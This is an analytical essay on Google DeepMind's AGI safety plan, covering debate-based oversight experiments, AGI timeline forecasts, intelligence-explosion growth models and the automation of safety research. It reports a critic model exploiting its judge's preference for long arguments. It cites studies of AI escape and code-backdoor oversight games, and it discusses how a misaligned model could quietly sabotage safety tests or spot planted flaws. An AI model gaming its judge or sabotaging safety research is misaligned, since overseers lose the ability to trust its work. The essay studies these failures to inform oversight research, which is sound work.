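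The difference in peak accuracy is small, but with a critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. That stability matters more in practice because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. The team solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, and thinks such exploitation probably happens by default. A short limit may be tolerable for a mathematics problem, but in the contract example, the critic might need more than 150 words to explain how several distant clauses interact.

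The plan generally keeps people involved in the judging, so how well they judge also matters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 participants in total. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements about a little-known scientific or technical development, and participants chose the statement they believed. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one statement, accuracy did not improve. Weighted votes by groups of judges gave the best result, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

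These are real improvements, but a judge who is right 57.6% of the time on a two-option question would provide a very noisy training signal. Accuracy started low partly because of the study's design, in which about half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Carro and colleagues also report that accuracy on related questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that difference was not statistically significant.

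Their AI judges gave mixed results. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Both models were already far more accurate than the people, so they had less room to improve. The evidence therefore supports a weaker contrast between humans and AI than the title suggests.

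### How far "moderately stronger" reaches

Although Shah and colleagues assume no ceiling on AI capability, they claim only that their oversight should work on a system with "moderately stronger capabilities or concepts" than its overseer's. It might fail on superintelligence, which they leave to later research. They argue that they don't need a method for arbitrarily strong systems now because, if capability grows without large jumps, bootstrapping can keep the overseers improving along with the systems they oversee.

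This removes the contradiction, but the plan then depends on the size of each step from one system to its successor and on how reliably each step succeeds. If each of five steps independently has a 90% chance of success, the whole chain has only a 59% chance.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how often weaker AI models can successfully oversee stronger ones. They had models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an adversary: debate, the party game Mafia, a search for hidden backdoors in computer code, and a role-play about an AI trying to escape from a company. They gave each model separate Elo ratings as overseer and as adversary, and compared these with its general ability as measured by Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on which answers people prefer. They fitted lines to the results and used them to calculate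 how often the best chain of overseers would succeed across a gap of 400 points in general ability. By the formula used for chess, a gap of that size gives the stronger side an expected score of 91%.

At this gap, the estimated success rate was 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors, 9.4% for the escape role-play and 51.7% for debate. The much higher rate for debate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random.

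These are extrapolations from simple games in which researchers told models to act as adversaries, so they don't measure how often real oversight would fail. The main debate experiment is more encouraging for the plan, because more capable judges did better while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. Stronger AI overseers might therefore keep up, but human judges won't improve that way from one generation to the next.

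The training experiment by Kenton and colleagues is an example of a moderate step. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself, and the model it trained peaked only eight percentage points higher. Even then, the team had to limit the critic's words to keep the training stable. Elasky and colleagues got good results across a much wider gap, but they did not train their models to exploit the judge. Neither result establishes how large a step is safe.

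Elasky and colleagues suggest that before relying on debate, a developer should check whether the critic is better than the judge at recognizing correct answers and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. The first check requires questions with known answers. For work that no person can judge, a developer would have to run it on easier questions and hope that the result carried over.

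## The assumption that very capable AI may arrive by 2030

The plan's third assumption is that nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive, so a wide range of dates, even early ones, is plausible. Shah and colleagues use "short timelines" to mean that someone develops Exceptional AGI before the end of the decade. They don't say how likely that is. Two people who put the chance at 10% and 60% could both accept the assumption, because it only commits a developer to preparing for the possibility.

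Several reports in April 2025 made this assumption sound like a forecast. The headline of Nolan's (2025) Fortune article is *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*, but the text makes the accurate and much weaker claim that AGI could plausibly arrive by then. Similarly, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the rival AI company Anthropic, writes in the title of his newsletter *Import AI 407* that DeepMind sees AGI by 2030, but calls it a possibility in the text. Slashdot's *DeepMind Details All the Ways AGI Could Wreck the World* quotes an Ars Technica report that the authors "project that it could happen by 2030", while Axios kept the paper's word, "plausibly".

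The Fortune headline also used a weaker standard than the plan, since a system that matches human skills falls short of Exceptional AGI, which is set at the 99th percentile. Google DeepMind contributed to the confusion. In the company's announcement, Dragan and colleagues wrote that AGI "could be here within the coming years", using the term in its usual, weaker sense. When Fortune asked about definitions, a Google spokesperson told Nolan that the plan's measures can apply to more than one definition of AGI and that a strict one is not central to the argument. That is reasonable for the safety measures, but a predicted date for AGI means little without a definition of AGI.

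### The forecasts in the plan

Shah and colleagues support the assumption mainly by pointing out how much forecasters disagree. The most detailed forecast they cite is Ajeya Cotra's from 2020. She used estimates of how much computation the human brain performs, such as during a lifetime of learning, to estimate how much it would take to train a transformative AI system. She then projected when a developer could afford that much, given falling hardware prices, better algorithms and growing budgets. Two years later she moved her median date 12 years earlier. Tom Davidson's 2023 forecast builds on her estimates of the training requirements and adds a model of economic growth in which spending on research increases.

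The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, asked whether an AI would pass a long version of the Turing test by 2029. In this version, each of three judges questions the AI and three people in separate two-hour interviews. The AI passes if at least two judges take it for a human.

| Forecast | What has to arrive | Estimate |
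|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI, with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution | Median 2052, 15% by 2036 |
| Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI | Median 2040, 15% by 2030 |
| Davidson, 2023 | Transformative AI | Median 2043 |
| AI Impacts, 2016, 2022 and 2023 | Unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% chance by 2061, 2060 and 2047 |
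| Metaculus, May 2020 and October 2024 | An AI that passes the long Turing test by 2029 | 26%, then 80% |

These targets all differ from Exceptional AGI. The AI Impacts target is harder, because it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people at everything. A researcher could expect it in 2047 and still expect Exceptional AGI fifteen years earlier. Transformative AI depends on how fast businesses adopt the technology as well as on what it can do. The Turing test is probably easier, since an AI can hold a convincing two-hour conversation without matching the best surgeons' knowledge or the best programmers' skill. To pass as human, it would have to hide any superhuman abilities.

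The numbers also measure different things. A median is the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not, but the assumption concerns the chance of arrival by 2030. Cotra's forecast has a median of 2040 but still gives transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, which is surely enough to justify preparing for it. Shah and colleagues say the Metaculus forecast is perhaps the best example of support for short timelines. It is the highest number they have, but its target is the least informative about Exceptional AGI. Cotra's 15% would have been better evidence. The forecasts are also not fully independent, because any error in Cotra's estimates of training requirements carries over into Davidson's forecast.

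In an earlier forecast, from 2021, Davidson deliberately ignored how AI works. He treated AGI as one of many ambitious research goals and, from how often such efforts succeed, estimated an 8% chance by 2036 of programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human for no more money. This is the lowest estimate the plan cites for the coming years, but 8% is still a lot for a technology that might cause severe harm.

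Forecasters have a poor record of predicting when AI will arrive. The economist Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. The statistician I. J. Good projected in 1970 that an intelligent machine would arrive around 1993, give or take ten years. People have also been too skeptical about new technology. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear power as "moonshine" days before Leo Szilard conceived of the neutron chain reaction. Armstrong and Sotala, whose 2015 analysis Shah and colleagues cite, examined 95 predictions about AI and could not distinguish experts' predictions from other people's. A strikingly large number of the predictions had AI arriving 15 to 25 years after they were made.

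The forecasts the plan cites fit this pattern. At the time of each forecast, Cotra's revised median was 18 years away, Davidson's was 20, and the last AI Impacts survey's was 24. This suggests giving little weight to the exact years, though the forecasts could still be right, since some generation of forecasters will eventually be correct to say "twenty years".

### Newer forecasts

Forecasts made in 2026 disagree at least as much. The AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, predicts when an "Automated Coder" will exist. It defines this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. In its next update,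 the group reported slightly shorter timelines again and somewhat more confidence in its model.

In late July 2026, Metaculus users expected a "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. The dates are about four years apart because the two questions use different thresholds.

The longest timelines come from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events). In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the median panelist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Someone who held both the 80% estimate and the experts' median date would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (half of 80%).

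The panel's definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Exceptional AGI sets a higher percentile but requires it only on "a wide range" of tasks, so a system that was excellent at most desk jobs and very bad at a few might count as Exceptional AGI without meeting the panel's definition. The 22 years between Kokotajlo's median and the experts' therefore partly reflect the difference between automating one profession and automating all of them. The panel's medians, 24 and 21 years away, are also in the range that Armstrong and Sotala found to be common.

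In an earlier paper on the same panel, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues found that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even a company that knew which expert to trust would therefore have to plan for a wide range of outcomes. Murphy and colleagues add that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' claims that superintelligence is imminent.

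Those leaders include people at Google DeepMind. According to Nolan, Legg, who co-wrote the plan, has for decades given 2028 as his median estimate for AGI. Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, said in March 2025 that AGI would likely arrive in five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI to surpass people at almost everything within two to three years. The plan's phrase "plausible by 2030" was cautious compared with these statements. People who run AI companies know about unpublished results, but they also have an interest in making their products seem momentous, and their definitions of AGI vary at least as much as other people's.

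*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, compares five groups of forecasters, all of which shortened their estimates in recent years. The review concludes that AGI before 2030 is within the range of expert opinion, but that none of the forecasts is reliable enough to rule it in or out. The plan assumes almost exactly this. The newer forecasts give no reason to abandon the assumption or to strengthen it into a prediction.

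### What an anytime approach selects

Because the date is so uncertain, the plan takes an anytime approach. Albanie told Filan that the plan's measures should be usable "at relatively short notice", which favours those that fit how companies already train and run their models.

Suppose a company discovers in March that the model it wants to release in June may be able to plan a serious cyberattack. The company already rewards the model for good answers during post-training, so it can add a critic to help judge those answers. It already runs the model on its own servers, so it can put a monitor between the model and its users and cut the model's permissions. But if its best safety method required a new kind of network, it would have to restart training from scratch and might be tempted to release the model without the method.

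Shah and colleagues name three kinds of research that don't fit this timetable and leave them out of the plan.

- Agent foundations is the theoretical study of systems that pursue goals. One of its problems is how to describe an agent that lets people switch it off without either resisting or trying to get itself switched off. A solution might apply to any powerful agent, however it was built.
- Formal methods are techniques for proving mathematically that a program does what its specification says. They can establish, for instance, that a program never writes to a certain part of memory. Nobody has a comparable specification for "does not manipulate its user", and today's models have billions of learned numbers to reason about.
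- The science of deep learning asks why training produces the behavior it does. A good theory might tell a developer in advance how a model will behave in situations that never came up in training, which robust training can currently only find out by trying more of them.

Shah and colleagues don't apply the readiness criterion strictly, though. Their plan includes interpretability, which is not yet ready to expose a deceptive model either. But interpretability researchers can at least work on existing models and share partial results as they go, whereas a partial proof of safety is of little use.

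Developers can use an anytime measure at short notice only as long as they keep the existing training process. If they abandoned it, a theory that applied to agents in general might be the only safety work ready to use.

### Choosing between a fast and a slow method

A simple calculation shows how the choice depends on dates. The numbers are invented for illustration. A company can pay for one of two safety methods. The fast one is ready now and removes 40% of the risk. The slow one will be ready in ten years and will then remove 80%, but it does nothing if dangerous AI arrives earlier. Call the chance of arrival within ten years p. The fast method removes 40% whatever happens, and the slow one removes 80% × (1 − p) on average. The fast method is better when

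40% > 80% × (1 − p)

which means when p is greater than one half. At p = 70%, the slow method removes only 24% of the risk on average. At p = 30%, it removes 56%.

This is awkward for the plan, because every median in the table above was more than ten years away when its author published it. If what they forecast was close enough to Exceptional AGI, those medians would favour the slow method. But that result depends on the slow research succeeding. If it had only an even chance of producing anything, it would remove 40% on average even after ten years, and the fast method would be at least as good for every value of p. Formal methods for large neural networks might well fail, so the case for fast methods depends as much on doubts about the alternatives as on short timelines.

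A company can also split its budget evenly between the two methods. Whether this helps depends on how well each method works with half the funding. Suppose each achieves three quarters of its full effect, because researchers solve the easier problems first. The fast method then removes 30% of the risk, and the slow one, if it is ready in time, removes 60% of what remains. The company reduces the risk by 30% if very capable AI arrives early and by 72% if it arrives late, since 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 of the risk is then left.

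| Chance of arrival within ten years | Fast method only | Slow method only | Half the money on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 72% | 68% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 51% |
| 90% | 40% | 8% | 34% |

With these numbers, the mixture is the best choice when p is between about 21% and 76%. That range covers most of the disagreement among forecasters, so the company would not need to settle it. But if half the money produced only half the effect, the mixture would remove only 36% when p is 50%, which is worse than either method alone. Diversifying is worthwhile when the first researchers in a neglected field achieve more than the hundredth researcher in a crowded one, which seems likely for fields as small as agent foundations.

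Albanie argued for a mixture when Filan asked how the plan handles the possibility of long timelines. He said that Google DeepMind's research portfolio is still somewhat diverse, which makes sense while dates are uncertain, although some of the projects would be of little use if progress became very fast. In that case, the company would concentrate on getting AI to do the safety research. In the example, this corresponds to starting with both methods and moving money to the fast one if p rises.

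Moving money from fast methods to slow ones is harder than the reverse. The company can adopt a fast method late, but a slow one needs ten years of research. If the company funds only fast methods until 2031, then learns that dangerous AI is still fifteen years away and starts on the slow method, that method will be ready in 2041 instead of 2036. More money would shorten the delay somewhat, and AI that speeds up research might shorten it a lot, but a field also needs people who have spent years on its problems.

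### If the timelines prove long

One objection to the plan is that it prepares for short timelines and neglects the research people would need if timelines are long. Its third assumption is that very capable AI could plausibly arrive at any of a broad range of dates, but only the early dates affect which measures it includes. If very capable AI arrives in 2045, people might have well-tested monitors and critics but no theory of when to trust them.

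Shah and colleagues reply that anytime measures are the right focus for "a frontier AI developer's mainline safety approach" and that other research also deserves investment. This amounts to a division of labour, since Google DeepMind has access to the most advanced models and needs safeguards for the next one, while a university mathematician can study agents without access to those models or a new one to make safe. But they don't say who should pay for long-term research or how much of it there should be. If every AI company focused on anytime measures and left the rest to others, long-term research would depend on universities and charitable donors, who have far less money.

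Errors in one direction are also harder to correct than errors in the other. A company that has no safeguards when dangerous AI arrives may not get a second chance, while a company that neglected theory for five years can still start. This is a good reason to put anytime measures first, but a weaker reason to postpone slow research, because the argument may look just as good in five years. If Exceptional AGI has not arrived by the end of 2030, it will probably still seem plausible by 2035, and a company that plans five years ahead will again find that a ten-year project takes too long. It could reach the same conclusion in 2035 and 2040 and never begin the project. To avoid that, it would have to reserve a fixed share of its safety budget for slow research, even when short timelines look likely.

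## The assumption that AI may speed up AI research

The plan's fourth assumption is that progress might accelerate through a feedback loop in which AI does research that helps to build better AI. Shah and colleagues claim only that the loop is plausible enough to plan for. They call the two possible outcomes "foom" and "fizzle", terms from a 2024 study by Erdil and colleagues of how research effort turns into new ideas. In a foom, an improvement in AI software raises AI's research output by a larger proportion than the improvement itself, and progress speeds up. In a fizzle, the proportion is smaller and progress slows down.

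In 1959, the statistician I. J. Good thought that an "explosion" would clearly follow once a machine could design a better one. He also guessed that there would be little warning, because no machine would be very useful until it was close to that point. That guess has turned out wrong, since AI developers already get a lot of help from systems that can't replace them. An explosion is also less certain than Good thought, because new ideas get harder to find.

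### When research feeds on itself

Shah and colleagues weigh these two forces with a simple growth model, which goes back to the economist Charles Jones:

(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of A, the efficiency of AI software, or how much AI work a company gets out of a given number of chips. I is the research input, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same research effort produces half the growth rate once efficiency has quadrupled. The exponent λ measures how much additional researchers help, given that they partly duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling the number of researchers only doubles the growth rate.

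As long as people do the research, I depends on hiring. Now suppose that AI does all of it, on a fixed stock of chips c. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so I = cA. Putting this into the equation gives

(1/A) dA/dt = θ c^λ A^(λ−β)

The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to research. Progress accelerates when r exceeds 1, because the growth rate then rises as efficiency rises, and slows when r is below 1.

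Each time efficiency doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. The table compares two hypothetical cases in which the first doubling takes six months.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.5, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, r | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the one before | 93% | 107% |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 3.2 months | 11.2 months |
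| Time for ten doublings (a 1,024-fold gain) | 3.7 years | 7.0 years |

In the first case, the time per doubling shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into seven and a half years. Real software must reach some limit before that, and Davidson and Houlden include the distance to that limit in their own model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

The value of r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but not its initial speed. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that soon after AI can fully automate AI R&D, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers would make progress ten times as fast, cutting a six-month doubling to about 18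 days. Even if each doubling then took 7% longer than the last, ten of them would take little more than eight months. A developer would have much less time to test its safeguards in this fizzle than in a foom that started from a six-month doubling.

Shah and colleagues point out that the model overstates growth by ignoring the experiments that researchers need to run, and understates it by holding the stock of chips fixed. The model also assumes that AI does all the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) relaxes this assumption. In its model, better technology makes AI research cheaper and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do, but the remaining human tasks limit how much research can speed up. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at the old speed, research could speed up at most tenfold, no matter how fast AI did the rest.

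### Estimates of the returns to research

Good data on frontier AI research are scarce, so Shah and colleagues rely on Erdil and colleagues' estimates for other software. The best data come from computer chess, where r is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 1.12, so even this estimate doesn't rule out acceleration, which requires r above 1. For computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, the median estimate is above 1, but the difference isn't statistically significant. Shah and colleagues conclude that r could plausibly be high enough, and these estimates don't support a much stronger conclusion.

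There is a simpler way to estimate r if efficiency has grown at a steady rate. In that case, growth in research input must have just made up for ideas getting harder to find, so r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Eth and Davidson found that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which implies that r is above 1.

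*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts r at exactly 1. Tom Cunningham works at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. His team counts the computation used for experiments as a research input, alongside people, and assumes that efficiency and research input both triple each year. The two growth rates are therefore equal, which makes r 1. However, the estimates of efficiency growth they list vary widely. Gundlach and colleagues' figure for pretraining at the largest scale is 2.5-fold a year, which would make r about 0.83. A 2026 estimate covering all stages of training is tenfold a year, which would make r 2.1. The available data therefore fit either a fizzle or a very strong foom, depending on which measure of progress one trusts.

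The estimates also share sources. According to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, both it and Eth and Davidson's paper draw heavily on 2024 work by Besiroglu and colleagues. Besiroglu also co-wrote the study that contains the chess estimate. Several papers that find acceleration plausible are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent papers would be.

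### Economists and AI researchers

Economists disagree about whether AI could cause explosive growth. Shah and colleagues cite Nordhaus, who concluded from economic data in 2021 that growth of 20% a year is at least a century away. In a 2018 survey of expert economists by Christensen and colleagues, the median forecast was global growth of 2% a year until 2100. Acemoglu predicted in 2024 that AI would add no more than 0.9% to US GDP over ten years. By contrast, Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed 12 arguments in 2023 and gave even odds that AI will make the economy grow roughly ten times as fast by the end of the century. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) think it more likely than not that AI will produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade.

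Most of these forecasts are about the whole economy, so they are only loosely relevant to the assumption. Shops, hospitals and building sites take a long time to change, and AI could transform research inside a few companies before it had much effect on GDP. Cunningham and colleagues describe this possibility as an acceleration in "narrow" capabilities, meaning those useful for improving algorithms. A feedback loop in AI research could still occur even if Acemoglu is right about the next ten years, and explosive growth by 2100 would be little evidence of whether AI research will accelerate by 2030.

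AI researchers are somewhat more open to the idea. In AI Impacts' surveys since 2016, most respondents have given at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. But the median respondent in the latest survey gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of that point. Both questions assume that machines can already do every task, a later stage than the one the plan addresses.

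Forecasts for the next few years are more useful here. Cunningham and colleagues report an August 2025 METR study in which experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance of an AI that could build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60%. These forecasts don't necessarily conflict, because such an AI might still build its successor no faster than people can. Even an 8% chance seems enough to justify planning for a change that would bring forward every deadline in a safety program.

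### Whether experiments need more chips

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts this among the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. Suppose a company's chips can run 1,000 experiments a month. If AI gives the company a hundred times as many researchers, it can still run only 1,000. The researchers might choose better experiments and learn more from each one, but they may reach a point where they can't test any promising idea without waiting for chips.

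How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace computation in research, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) applies this measure to the growth model. If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and progress accelerates when r exceeds 1, as before. If σ is below 1, they are complements, so a shortage of one limits the value of the other, and the fixed stock of chips caps research effort. Progress can then accelerate only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that condition fairly implausible, since it would mean that even a constant number of human researchers is enough for an explosion.

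Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. They therefore appeared to be substituting computation for people, and the first model gives a σ of 2.58. A second model counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest AI models. Those AI models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computation got cheaper. This second model gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

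Both estimates rest on 27 data points and some rough guesses. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computation, so they assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training every year. In the second model, this assumption fixes the number of possible large experiments before any estimation. An Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts OpenAI's 2024 ratio of research to training computation closer to nine to one. The error would not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" if it changed.

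The dispute then depends on how large an experiment has to be. Eth and Davidson expect better algorithms to reduce the compute each experiment needs, so that the same chips can run more experiments. That works if researchers can test an idea on a model of fixed ability. If they have to test it near the size of the largest model, and the company uses all the compute it saves to train a larger one, the number of experiments stays the same. It therefore matters a lot whether small experiments predict the results of large ones. A company that can extrapolate reliably from experiments a thousandth of the full size can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-size experiment, and AI might be better than people at such extrapolation.

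The history of the transformer is a reason for caution. Gundlach and colleagues found that its advantage over the older LSTM grew with scale, so a small test would have undervalued it. Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme formula to illustrate the problem, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computation used for training. Once A is larger than T, improving the algorithms further does nothing until the company gets more chips.

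A company could test this directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computation, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. Ho and Whitfill also call for experiments in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, and note that experts "disagree wildly" on how much AI researchers would accelerate progress. Until someone runs such tests, the compute bottleneck is a good reason to doubt an explosion, but a safety plan can't count on it.

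### How strong the loop is in 2026

The plan's model describes what would happen after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself, meaning that AI progress would accelerate even if the number of people and chips stopped growing. Their condition multiplies three factors:

r × (research effort gained from more capable AI) × (capability gained from more efficient software) > 1

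They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale. Shah and Albanie co-wrote the paper behind it. They set r at 1 and the third factor at 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The loop then sustains itself if each additional point raises research effort by at least 15%, which means that doubling efficiency must at least double research effort. The plan's model assumes this by setting I equal to cA.

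To see how close AI companies are to a self-sustaining loop, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of this period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling the efficiency of the software yields only 48% more research, which is too little for the loop to sustain itself.

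Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and parts of it could easily be off in either direction. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it comes from the staff's own impressions. In METR's survey of technical workers, people reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2% to 4% per point. But an average over 16 points doesn't show recent changes. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent gain would be 19% per point, above the threshold. The threshold also depends on r, and with the tenfold estimate of efficiency growth it would fall to about 7%, which the reported 9% already exceeds. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that the loop can't yet sustain itself, and even weaker evidence about whether it could next year.

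Other figures come from the companies themselves:

- Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, had cut the training time of a language model by 1%. At the eight-month halving time for training computation, this is about three and a half days' worth of ordinary progress.
- Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also compared choices that people and its models made in AI research. The models released in 2025 did better than the people 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, did better 64% of the time.
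- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation spent on running AI for coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

All of these measures are rising, but none shows how much faster AI itself is improving. Developers can produce more code without making more progress, and a hundredfold increase in a share is hard to interpret if nobody outside knows how small the share was. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what companies spend on running AI for research. They ask companies to publish this spending, the growth of their algorithmic efficiency, and the share of technical advances that AI produced. A developer that follows the plan needs the same numbers to tell whether acceleration has begun.

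The gains are also uneven. On tests of AI research, models usually beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimization problem, but they often fail at complex debugging. This unevenness could make progress speed up only briefly. Suppose two parts of a training process each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated that part's computation, training would become only twice as efficient. For progress to keep accelerating, AI would also have to improve the other part. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where checking results takes few resources, such as making a model run faster, and smaller gains where it takes many, such as designing a new kind of network.

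### Handing safety research to AI

If AI research accelerates, people working at today's speed will fall behind, so the plan is for AI to take over safety research too. At first, AI tools would help the company's researchers, who would later delegate increasingly complex work to AI. Eventually, Shah and colleagues expect AI will have to do "the vast majority of the cognitive labor relevant to AI safety". They consider the transition a time of higher risk because progress will be fast and people will have to make decisions quickly. People would also need efficient ways to check the safety research that AI produced.

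Some safety researchers make this handover their main goal. Filan mentioned *The Checklist*, an essay by Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman that is built around automating safety work. Filan asked why Google DeepMind says its plan is not primarily aimed at such automation, when acceleration would force the company to rely on it so heavily. Albanie replied that the plan would shift to that approach if AI development sped up. The company could then be relying on automated safety research soon after deciding it needs it, so work on making that research trustworthy has to start earlier. Eth and Davidson likewise recommend putting robust safeguards in place before AI automates AI research, and watching for early signs of acceleration.

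### Bootstrapping

Bootstrapping is the main way to make automated safety research trustworthy. Suppose a company has a model that it has good reason to trust and is training a more capable one. The company uses the trusted model to criticize the new model's answers, search for situations in which the new model might misbehave, and look for flaws in the safety case. People check the most important results. If the new model passes, the company uses it to check the next one.

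Only the first line of defense can support this, because the plan needs the first model to be good at safety research and to try to do it well. The second line can stop an untrusted model from copying its weights or running a dangerous command, but it can't make the model try to do good research. A misaligned model assigned to design safety tests could leave out the ones its successor would fail. The omission would look much like an honest mistake, and limiting the model's permissions would not prevent it, because the model would be doing permitted work. A company could plant known flaws in a system and check whether the model reported them. That would catch careless sabotage, but a capable model might recognize the planted flaws.

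Bootstrapping can also go wrong without sabotage. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, a judge that favoured long arguments led its critic to write longer ones. If a trusted model had the same weakness, it would reward its successor for long safety reports, and the successor might then favour them too when it became the judge. A flaw like this could pass through several generations. Checks by people or differently trained models would help if these checkers did not share the flaw.

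Albanie thought these difficulties could well become the bottleneck for AI progress, though this would apply only to a company that waited for a strong enough safety case.

### If safety research falls behind

Shah and colleagues expect safety work to keep up because the same AI labour can do both capabilities and safety research. A company that can suddenly run a hundred times as many AI researchers can assign some of them to safety. A surge in capability that looked abrupt in calendar time would then look closer to the trend when measured against the amount of thought spent preparing for it.

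This works only if AI is about as useful for safety research as for capability research, and there is reason to doubt that. People can check an AI researcher's claim to have made training 5% faster by running the training and timing it, but no such measurement can check its claim that a model will not deceive people in untested situations. If AI helps most where results are easy to check, as Cunningham and colleagues expect, it could speed up much of capability research first and safety research later.

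Suppose that developing a new generation of models and doing the safety research for it each take a year now. If AI makes development ten times as fast but safety research only four times as fast, development will take about five weeks and safety research 13. The company then has to either delay each generation by about eight weeks, which a competitor may not do, or release it before the safety research is finished.

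A company could also move AI researchers from capability to safety. To catch up, safety research would have to speed up by another factor of 2.5. If λ is also 0.5 for safety research, this takes 2.5², or about six times as many AI researchers. A company that had put 5% of its AI researchers on safety would need to put about 31% on it. If the delay comes from people checking the results, more AI researchers won't shorten it, and the company will need better ways to check, which amplified oversight is meant to provide.

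Some safety research could speed up more than capability research. If a shortage of chips for experiments holds back AI progress, research that mostly requires thinking would slow down less. Mathematical work on agents and formal methods needs few chips, and a computer can check a formal proof. The plan leaves these fields out as too slow, but they might be among the first in which AI could do reliable safety research.

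## The assumption that capability grows without large jumps

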